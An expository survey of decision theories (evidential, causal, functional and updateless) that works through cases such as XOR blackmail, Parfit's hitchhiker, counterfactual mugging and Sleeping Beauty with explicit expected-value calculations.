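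The defence fails if the lesion works through something the agent cannot detect, for example by changing what the agent values without the agent knowing its own values. Extending the defence to cover such cases means assuming that the agent can inspect everything that will determine its choice. But such an agent would already know what it was going to do, so its choice would not be evidence of anything. It would then act the same way under EDT as under CDT, and defect against its twin.

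So an evidential theorist needs the defence to work for the lesion but not for the twin. The two cases differ because the agent has the craving from the start and can notice it before deciding, whereas a twin's choice is correlated with the result of the agent's deliberation, which the agent doesn't have until it has finished deliberating. Looser resemblances are harder to classify. A participant in Neal's town who has already noticed her upbringing and her leanings may learn very little more about the prediction from her choice. In that case EDT would favour taking both boxes there as well.

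### The letter about termites

A harder case for EDT is *XOR blackmail*, which does not depend on hidden influences at all. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is the case:

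- there are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter arrives. If the agent pays, it can conclude that there are no termites, so it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, it can conclude that there are termites, so it loses $1,000,000. An agent following EDT therefore pays, although paying does nothing about termites. (Yudkowsky calls the case the *termite dilemma*, since the predictor has not threatened to do any harm and this isn't blackmail in the usual sense.)

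The tickle defence does not help, because the agent may know its own mind perfectly. Paying is correlated with having a termite-free house only because of the rule for sending letters, and only among people who have received one. If 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and 1% of the houses in each group have termites, then each group has 10 infested houses. Of those who would pay, the 990 without termites get letters, and they pay $990,000 in total. Of those who would refuse, only the 10 with termites get letters, and they pay nothing. Willingness to pay changes who gets a letter but does not reduce the number of infested houses.

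An evidential theorist can avoid this result by evaluating policies instead of acts, using the probabilities the agent had before the letter came. Let t be the prior probability of termites. The expected losses are:

- with a policy of paying, $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t)
- with a policy of refusing, $1,000,000t

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − t), which is $990 when t is 1%. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a slightly different calculation, in which an agent disposed to pay loses the $1,000 even when it has termites, although it would never get the letter in that case. Refusing is better on either calculation.

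Twins still cooperate when they choose by policy, because their policies are just their acts. But an agent with a policy of refusing is in an uncomfortable position once it opens the letter. It learns that its house is almost certainly infested, and it must refuse while knowing that people who pay on receiving such letters have no termites. An evidential theorist who still judges acts rather than policies can insist that the agent should now go by this evidence.

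Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right that EDT recommends managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong case to show it, because theories other than EDT also favour one-boxing there. XOR blackmail supports the charge more directly, since the agent pays only to change what it should believe about its house.

### Agents that predict themselves

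The examples so far have assumed the correlation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) ask how an agent could come to believe in it by learning. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and plans for the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment, so it never takes an action as evidence about which environment it is in.

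Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*, each of which includes the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions count as evidence about which universe is real. If w(υ) is the weight of universe υ, and υ(a) is the probability that the agent does a in that universe, then by Bayes' rule the weight of υ given that the agent does a is proportional to w(υ)υ(a).

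An example shows how cooperation can follow. Suppose the agent gives 45% of its weight to universes in which it and another player run the same program and both cooperate, 45% to universes in which they run the same program and both defect, and 10% to universes in which each chooses independently with even odds. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, it rules out the universes where both defect. The probability that the other player cooperates rises to 0.95, and the expected payoff is 1.9 for cooperating and 1.1 for defecting. The agent reasons evidentially by applying an ordinary rule for updating beliefs, without any special rule for twins. Meulemans and colleagues give two sources of similarity between agents: a common origin, as with several AI systems built from one base model, and independent discovery of the same solution to a problem.

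The main convergence result assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the universe it is actually in. Agents that satisfy this assumption come to play approximately a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with others'. This equilibrium concept draws on dependency equilibria. Under further conditions, the agents also approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which those beliefs reflect the true similarities between agents.

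The assumption is hard to satisfy when agents predict each other. If one agent adds the other's policy to the hypotheses it considers, its own best policy may change to one the other agent has not considered. If the other agent then adds that policy to its own hypotheses, its behaviour can change too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by proving that there is a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

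They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description covers both, so the prior gives it more weight. This provides a general reason to expect similarity before seeing any evidence of it, which Hofstadter's version of the evidential view lacked. But the theorem guarantees only *some* information, which may be too little for EDT to favour cooperating. If another player matches the agent's choice 60% of the time, the choice is informative, but EDT still favours defecting with the payoffs in the twin table.

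The results are also limited because an agent learns from what happens, so it gets no direct evidence about what would accompany acts it never takes. Its beliefs about those acts can stay wrong, even though its policy looks best partly because of them. These agents also condition on their observations before acting, so they would presumably pay if they received the letter about termites.

### Justice between generations

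*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) applies evidential reasoning to ethics. It starts from the contractualist idea, familiar from John Rawls, that just principles are those that rational, self-interested people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they are. This idea has difficulty justifying saving for future generations. If everyone behind the veil belongs to the same generation, they have no selfish reason to save for later ones, even if they don't know which generation it is. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and the choosers can't affect that.

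The choosers' position is much like that of a twin whose counterpart has already chosen. Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the choosers should regard their agreement as evidence of the principles their society follows, and should choose by EDT. Contractualists already assume that everyone, past and future, complies with the chosen principles. Choosing a principle that requires saving is therefore welcome evidence that earlier generations saved, which gives purely selfish choosers a reason to choose it. If they viewed their choice this way but followed CDT, they would have no preference between principles.

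The proposal also addresses a puzzle about choosers who don't know which generation they belong to. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation exists and lives much better. If the choosers think their decision *causes* one of these outcomes, they can infer that they are the first generation, because their own existence can't depend on their decision, and so they save nothing. If their choice is only evidence of the outcome, they can't infer this. Choosing to save leaves open that they belong to the second generation, which they would be glad to learn.

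In this setting the correlation comes from the assumption of full compliance, so nobody has to discover it or defend it against the smoking lesion. What remains unsettled is how the choosers should estimate their prospects when a generation might not exist. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, not saving gives the first generation a well-being of 5. Saving gives it 1, with an even chance that a second generation will exist and have 13. There are three ways to value saving:

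- Average what each possible generation can expect if it exists: (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
- Treat the three possible positions as equally likely, namely the first generation with a successor, its successor, and the first generation without one: (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- Take the average well-being in each outcome, then weight the outcomes by their chances: ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4.

Saving is therefore better than not saving, equally good, or worse, depending on the method. Gustafsson and Mogensen choose the last method, which amounts to maximising expected average well-being. When choices come in sequence, either of the other two methods can lead the choosers to follow one plan when another available plan would have the same people exist and make each of them better off, however chance events turn out.

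## Functional decision theory and the shared computation

An evidential theorist has to explain why an agent should take account of its correlation with a twin but ignore its correlation with a lesion. Functional decision theory (FDT) distinguishes the two cases by the source of the correlation. An agent following FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would be best if every instance of that function returned it. The twin runs the same function as the agent, but the lesion does not.

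### From Drescher to FDT

The idea predates the name "functional decision theory". In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that an act can be a means to something it does not cause, through what he called a subjunctive means-end relation. If so, it can be rational to act for the sake of something one knows is already the case. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued that choice is possible even in a deterministic universe. A theory of this kind needs that claim, because a deterministic computation has only one possible result for a given input.

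Yudkowsky restated the idea in terms of computation. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) proposes choosing as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation one carries out, including every other instance or simulation of it. His argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. If you know the exact initial state of each machine, the usual rules for causal graphs imply that seeing the display on Mars gives you no more information about the display on Venus. But if you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you can infer what Venus shows from seeing 56,088 on Mars. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow from it to each display. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know the result of its own computation either, so the graph needs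 a node for that result too.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this into FDT in 2017. In their terms, two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. Their example is two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. The calculators don't need a shared history, and would also agree if one were built by humans and the other by aliens who had discovered arithmetic separately. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

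A prediction can therefore be accurate without depending on the agent's function. In an example from Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed agent following FDT takes both boxes, since a different output from its function would not change its eye colour. Neal's predictor, which uses church lists and bowling scores, looks more like this one than like a twin, so FDT would presumably favour taking both boxes in that town too.

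### The rule and its graph

Yudkowsky and Soares give the rule as

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E[U \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = a)],$$

where "argmax" picks out the act *a* for which the expected utility is highest. The function has three inputs:

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution, which also covers the outputs of mathematical functions that the agent hasn't worked out.
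- *G* is a graph showing what would change along with what. Its arrows can run from a mathematical fact to a physical event, which the arrows of an ordinary causal graph cannot.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.

The *do* operation is the one CDT uses, except that it starts from the function's output and follows the arrows of *G*.

The equation looks circular because FDT appears on both sides. On the left it is the act the agent ends up with, and on the right it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for this result. The agent can include the variable before it knows the value, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

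For the twins, the graph has a single node at the top for the output of their shared function. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and the twin's act, and from each act to the payoff. If someone has predicted the agent's choice by modelling its reasoning, another arrow runs from the top node to the prediction. No arrow connects the two acts, so when an agent following CDT sets its own act, the twin's act is unchanged. An agent following FDT applies the slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," and sets the top node, which determines both acts.

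### Why the agent cooperates but smokes

With the payoffs in the twin table, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Set the function's output to "cooperate". Both arrows carry the change down, so both players cooperate and the agent gets 2.
2. Set the output to "defect". Both players defect and the agent gets 1.
3. Choose the output with the higher value, which is "cooperate".

An agent that has reasoned this way may become certain that it will cooperate, and therefore that its twin will too. It still could not expect to collect 3 by defecting, because imagining its own defection means imagining that the function returns "defect", in which case the twin also defects.

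Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for the same reason. They argue that changing the agent's act while holding the twin's fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 when the sum is still 7336. Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that causal theorists imagine anything like this. He says that when they suppose the agent takes one box, they also suppose that its decision function returns "one box". This seems right if the predictor is fallible, since the imagined situation is one in which the predictor made a mistake. The reply is less convincing for exact copies of a deterministic agent, because the same function would have to return two different answers.

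The smoking lesion problem needs a different graph. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who enjoys it, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The lesion makes people enjoy smoking, so the agent might be running either of two functions, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who slightly dislike it. The agent can't tell which. The graph has an arrow from the lesion to the cancer and another from the lesion to the agent's act, because the lesion determines which function controls the act. No arrow runs from either function to the lesion or the cancer.

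Let p be the probability that the agent has the lesion, and q the probability that the other function, the one for people who dislike smoking, returns "smoke". The function for people who enjoy smoking then runs like this:

1. Set its own output to "smoke". The chance of having the lesion is still p, so the expected value is p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + $1,000q).
2. Set its own output to "refrain". The expected value is p × $10,000 + (1 − p)($990,000 + $1,000q).
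3. Smoking is better by $1,000p, so return "smoke".

The difference is multiplied by p because this function controls the act only if the agent has the lesion. Unlike in the tickle defence, the agent doesn't have to notice a craving first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused, partly because it makes the agent ignorant of its own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. FDT similarly refuses to pay in response to the letter about termites, because the function's output doesn't affect whether there are termites.

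A lesion that interferes with the agent's choice more directly is harder to deal with. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case from James Joyce in which an agent can shoot at a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten of those with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters lose about 17 on average.

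A lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that it affects whether the agent obeys the function at all. In the version they work out, the agent ignores FDT with probability y, whether or not it has the lesion. Returning "shoot" is then worth

$$(1-y)(0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10) = 2(1-y),$$

and the agent shoots. They say that any tendency of shooters to do worse comes from factors that FDT doesn't control. An evidential theorist might reply that an agent who can't tell whether it is obeying FDT should still find the record of other shooters alarming.

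### Death in Damascus

FDT differs most sharply from CDT when making a plan gives the agent a reason to change it. Levinstein and Soares adapt a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000, and he will survive only if he and Death are in different cities. Death perfectly predicted the man's choice yesterday and must now go to the predicted city.

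Suppose the man follows CDT and is 90% sure that he will stay. He then thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so staying looks worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as he leans toward fleeing, he becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. In Joyce's version of CDT, he keeps adjusting until he is 50.05% sure of staying, at which point both options look worth $499.50 and he may choose either. He may therefore pay the dollar to flee, even though he knows throughout that he will die.

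Under FDT, the man's decision function determines both where he goes and where Death goes, so he dies whether he stays or flees. He stays because fleeing would also cost him a dollar. EDT gives the same answer, so the story counts against CDT but doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

In a variant due to Ahmed, travel is free and the man can pay $1 to let a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, choose his city. By FDT, the coin is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and doing without it is worth nothing. By CDT, at least one of the two cities always looks worth $500 or more, so he turns the coin down and dies. In another variant, he can climb Mount Olympus, where dying would be worth $500 to him because he would talk to the gods, and surviving would be worth −$1. For any fixed location of Death, both cities are better than Olympus, so a CDT agent never climbs and dies in one of the cities with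 nothing. An FDT agent dies on Olympus with $500. Schwarz says in his report that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets the coin case wrong.

A causal theorist can sometimes get the cooperative answer by supposing that the agent may be a simulation, but this doesn't always work. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a deterministic agent that someone simulates three times in identical circumstances, each time with the choice to press a button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press, and loses $1 for every press. By FDT, pressing is worth $997 and doing nothing $0. But a CDT agent that expects both other copies to do nothing, or both to press, concludes that its own press would only lose it a dollar. A reader of the essay points out that a CDT agent that can randomise could settle on the best policy, although never pressing would also be stable, and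 more robustly so.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In all these cases the agent chooses before it finds out what the others did, but in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem it chooses afterwards. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

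Once in the city, an agent following CDT has nothing to gain by paying. An agent following EDT doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is safe and paying would just be bad news about its bank balance. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them both behind. In FDT's graph, the function's output affects the driver's judgement, and through it whether the agent reaches the city at all. Count being left behind as 0, and suppose that the driver is equally accurate about agents that will pay and agents that won't. Then:

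- returning "pay" is worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- returning "refuse" is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The agent pays. Its calculation gives it a 99% chance of being in the desert if it refuses, even though it is standing in the city when it makes the calculation. If it treated its being in the city as fixed, it would value paying at $999,000 and refusing at $1,000,000, and it would keep the money.

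An ordinary causal graph never raises this difficulty, since the effects of an act come after it and the agent can't have observed them yet. In FDT's graph, the agent may already have seen something downstream of its own decision. *Operationalizing FDT* therefore distinguishes two steps that a *do* operation could include. It could cut the arrows leading into the function's node, and it could also make the agent forget what it has observed downstream. The hitchhiker's choice depends only on the second step:

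| | Remember what is downstream | Forget what is downstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut the arrows into the node** | Refuses | Pays |
| **Leave those arrows in place** | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

The two versions that pay act differently in another case. Suppose an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Suppose also that burning the money does not affect whether it dies. The agent burns the money if it leaves the arrows in place, but not if it cuts them.

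Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the agent to pay. They explain that it responds to an observation by switching to the node for its output *given that observation*, not by updating its probabilities. Their worked example is less clear. It is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money there. Their formula conditions on the agent's seeing the million, but their calculation gives the box a 99% chance of being empty if the function returns "take both". If the formula held the observation fixed, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so the agent would take both. They get the agent to take one box only by letting the observation vary with the choice. In a footnote, they say they would rather have the agent choose a whole policy,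 but they set that version aside because they think it makes no difference to their cases.

Schwarz objects in his report that FDT can judge an act by situations in which the agent never performs it. The hitchhiker's refusal to pay looks bad because an agent that would refuse usually dies in the desert and never gets the chance to refuse. He suggests formulating the theory only in terms of what would happen if FDT returned A for this problem, rather than what would happen if the agent did A. That would make the theory clearer, but it would also make it more obvious that the agent is disregarding what it can see.

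### Where the graph comes from

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates two ideas that FDT combines. It defines FDT as CDT with two changes. First, the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and doesn't condition on what it has observed. Second, the graph's arrows represent logical causation instead of physical causation. If D̃ is the agent's decision rule, the agent picks the rule d̃ with the highest value of

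$$E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})].$$

This simplifies the published theory, in which the agent chooses only its response to the observation it has actually made. The simplification makes it easy to see what each change does:

| | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Takes both | Defects |
| **CDT with the first change only** | Takes one | Defects |
| **CDT with the second change only** | Takes both | Cooperates |
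| **FDT** | Takes one | Cooperates |

The second change creates a problem. To apply EDT, an agent can watch similar agents facing the same problem and record what they do and what they get. To apply CDT, it can run an experiment that assigns acts at random. But no experiment can make a computation return a different output and then check what else changes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent following FDT would learn its graph. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this may be the largest open problem for the theory. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests working out the graph from which logical facts are informative about which others. An agent that already knew the facts could return to the beliefs it held before it learned them, or it could check whether the arguments for two facts share structure, which requires no forgetting.

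In a thought experiment, whoever describes the case supplies the graph, and functional decision theory's answer can depend on how they draw it. Levinstein and Soares consider an agent that could press a button to kill all psychopaths, and that believes only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath consists in what one would decide in various circumstances, the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to whether it is a psychopath, and the agent doesn't press the button. They acknowledge that psychopathy might instead bypass the agent's reasoning and act directly on its behaviour. There would then be no such arrow, and an agent that was initially fairly sure it was not a psychopath might press the button.

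Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, declined to be a co-author of the FDT paper because it relies on such graphs. Dai thinks the agent may be able to do without them by treating the output of its own source code as uncertain and conditioning on the statement that the code returns "cooperate", as an evidential theorist would. Dai finds this simpler and knows of no compelling argument for the causal style of reasoning, but accepts that the evidential version has unsolved problems and supports research on both. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the same possibility and one of the obstacles to it. For every output the code doesn't return, the agent would be conditioning on a false mathematical statement, and they know of no definition of conditional probability that works in that case.

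## Updateless decision theory and the choice of a policy

Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) eight years before Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT, and UDT agents already conditioned on the output of their own source code. Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior, then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it has received. In Dai's first version the agent chose one output at a time, and a 2010 revision had it choose a whole policy instead.

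The agent in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) is a program with source code S. It receives its memories and sensory data as an input string X and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, which calls S as a subroutine wherever the agent has a decision to make. If the world program calls S with the input X in three places, perhaps for two copies and a predictor's simulation, all three calls return Y. The agent doesn't have to work out which of the three it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums this up as "You're all your copies at once." As in FDT, the same reasoning applies to a predictor that runs different code, if that code always gives the same output as S.

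The agent may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility function U over their execution histories, the complete records of what happens when they run. A "mathematical intuition" M supplies the probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as follows. On receiving X, return the output Y with the highest value of

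$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

where E ranges over combinations of histories, one for each program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would occur if the agent returned Y on receiving X.

The observation X appears only inside that "if". When the agent receives X, it doesn't lower the probability of worlds in which X never arrives, so it performs no Bayesian update. Dai left open how M should assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

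### How updating reappears

Dai uses an urn to show that an agent that never updates can still act just as a learner would. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability q that the next ball is red. It scores log q if the ball is red and log(1 − q) if it is white, and it aims to maximise its expected total score.

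Suppose the first ball was red. By the prior, 2/9 of all possible orders begin with two reds, and 5/18 begin with a red and then a white. What the agent says after seeing one red ball affects its score only in those orders, so it picks the q that maximises

$$\tfrac{2}{9}\log q + \tfrac{5}{18}\log(1-q) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant covers all the scores that this answer can't affect. The best q is 4/9, which is also the Bayesian answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. A Bayesian divides both coefficients by 1/2, the probability that the first ball is red, and gets 4/9 and 5/9, but this doesn't change which q is best.

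Updating is a safe shortcut unless an agent's response to an observation affects outcomes in worlds where the agent doesn't make that observation. In that case, UDT and ordinary Bayesian decision-making can recommend different actions.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Nesov stipulates that paying has no further effects, that the agent will never meet Omega again, and that the agent heard of the game too late to commit to a choice in advance.

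Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

An agent following UDT pays because the world program uses the agent's answer in both branches, directly on tails and through Omega's prediction on heads, and the agent still gives each branch a probability of 1/2. Omega doesn't have to be a good predictor. If paying rather than refusing raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by d, paying is better whenever ½ × $10,000 × d exceeds ½ × $100, that is, whenever d exceeds 0.01.

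Agents following CDT or EDT refuse when Omega asks, but might have agreed earlier. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, works out what they would do if they could commit themselves at different times:

| Time of commitment | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines the agent | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After that, but before the agent learns the result of the toss | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
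| After the agent learns that it was tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

CDT favours committing only while the commitment can still affect the prediction. EDT favours committing until the agent learns the coin's result, which removes the correlation between paying and winning. The table applies to an agent that gives no probability to being Omega's simulation. If the agent gives this some probability, CDT and EDT may also recommend paying.

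One of Nesov's readers objects that there could just as easily be a "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would have *refused* Omega. Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Even when Omega appears, an agent that doesn't update on this can't dismiss No-mega. It pays only because its prior makes predictors like Omega likely enough compared with predictors like No-mega. UDT's choices therefore depend heavily on the prior, and even more so if a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

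### Why choosing single acts is not enough

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the LessWrong page, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets the agent ask for $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads. UDT 1.0 compares its two possible answers on heads, but it only estimates what it would answer on tails. Let q be the probability it assigns to asking for $20 on tails, and assume that its answer on heads doesn't change this estimate. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q, and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is below 1/3. If it made the same estimate about heads after the coin landed tails, it would ask for $10 then too. It therefore gets $10, and it was right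 that it was unlikely to ask for $20 on tails.

The agent could instead reason that one program will probably give the same answer to two such similar questions, in which case it would ask for $20. But this reasoning doesn't help in the game that led Dai to revise the theory, where two copies receive different inputs and do well only if they give *different* outputs. If a copy is sure that the other will give the same output, it sees no good option. One can build into UDT 1.0's mathematical intuition the expectation that the other copy will give the complementary answer, but then whoever writes the intuition has solved the game for the agent.

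Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, puts the input aside at first. It considers every function f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and calculates

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

It then finds the policy f\* with the highest value and returns f\*(X). In the $10 or $20 game there are four policies:

- ask for $10 either way, worth $10
- ask for $20 either way, worth $20
- ask for $10 on heads and $20 on tails, worth nothing
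- ask for $20 on heads and $10 on tails, worth nothing

The agent picks the second and gets $20. In the game that requires different outputs, two policies tie for best, but copies that run the same code will break the tie in the same way.

As McAllister points out, the calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f\* needs to do it only once. But even doing it once can be impractical, because k possible outputs and n possible inputs give kⁿ policies. An agent that receives ten binary digits and answers yes or no has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, far more than it could check one by one.

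### Ten people and a coin

Planning and updating can also conflict when there are no predictors or copies. A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh posed the following problem to show that a similar puzzle of Yudkowsky's, about copies waking in green and red rooms, doesn't depend on copying. Ten people who all want to help a charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin, picks one of them at random as a "decider" on heads and nine of them on tails, and tells each person only whether they are a decider. Each decider then says yes or no. The charity receives nothing if they disagree, and otherwise receives:

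| | All deciders say yes | All deciders say no |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads (one decider)** | $100 | $700 |
| **Tails (nine deciders)** | $1,000 | $700 |

If the ten could plan together, they would compare ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550 for yes with $700 for no, and agree on no. But a person who learns that they are a decider has evidence about the coin:

$$P(\text{tails} \mid \text{decider}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

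Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, compared with $700 for saying no. Every decider can reason this way, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $150 less on average than if they all said no.

The 90% is correct. If the organiser repeated the game many times, nine-tenths of all the deciders would be in games where the coin landed tails. The problem comes from combining the 90% with the assumption that all the deciders answer alike, because each of the nine deciders on tails then counts the full $1,000 as the result of their own answer. If each takes credit for only a ninth of it, answering yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110. By the same method, answering no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as $550 and $700, so no is again the better answer.

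A decider following CDT can keep the 90% probability of tails without dividing anything. If they expect any other deciders to say no, as planned, saying yes produces a disagreement on tails and is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10, so they stick to no. But if they expect the others to say yes, yes is worth $910 and no only $70, so the worse plan is also stable.

The answer no follows directly from UDT, because UDT compares the two policies using the prior. Whether the problem counts against other theories is disputed. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* rejects the claim that standard probability and decision theory go wrong in Yudkowsky's version. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that beliefs about one's own location have independent support and shouldn't be rejected just because they fit badly with EDT. Someone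 who takes this view could accept the $910 calculation and the departure from the original plan.

### What should all of us do?

When an agent has copies, people disagree even about the probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

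Dai met a similar difficulty years before UDT. An assumption about self-location seemed to give a bad result for two copies of one person. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) attributed this result to leaving out game theory, which was needed because the copies' decisions interact.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question of probability altogether. At each awakening, someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and he asks how much she should pay for it. A halfer might be expected to pay up to 50p and a thirder up to about 67p. Armstrong instead has Beauty ask on Sunday what she would want all her later selves to do. Suppose that any profit goes to a cause she cares about. On tails she buys twice, so a rule of buying at price x is worth

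$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) + \tfrac12 \times (-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

and she should buy below £2/3. If she cares about the average well-being of her awakened selves, the second purchase adds nothing to the average. The rule is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should buy only below £1/2. The coin's probability is 1/2 in both sums, so the difference comes entirely from her values.

Someone watching Beauty's purchases could not tell which probability or decision theory she was using. Suppose she adds up the profits from all her purchases. A halfer who follows EDT counts both purchases on tails and pays up to £2/3. A thirder who follows CDT counts only one but thinks tails twice as likely as heads, so she also pays up to £2/3. A thirder who follows EDT would pay up to £4/5, because she counts the second awakening once in the probability and again in the payoff. The $910 calculation in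 Psy-Kosh's problem double-counts in the same way.

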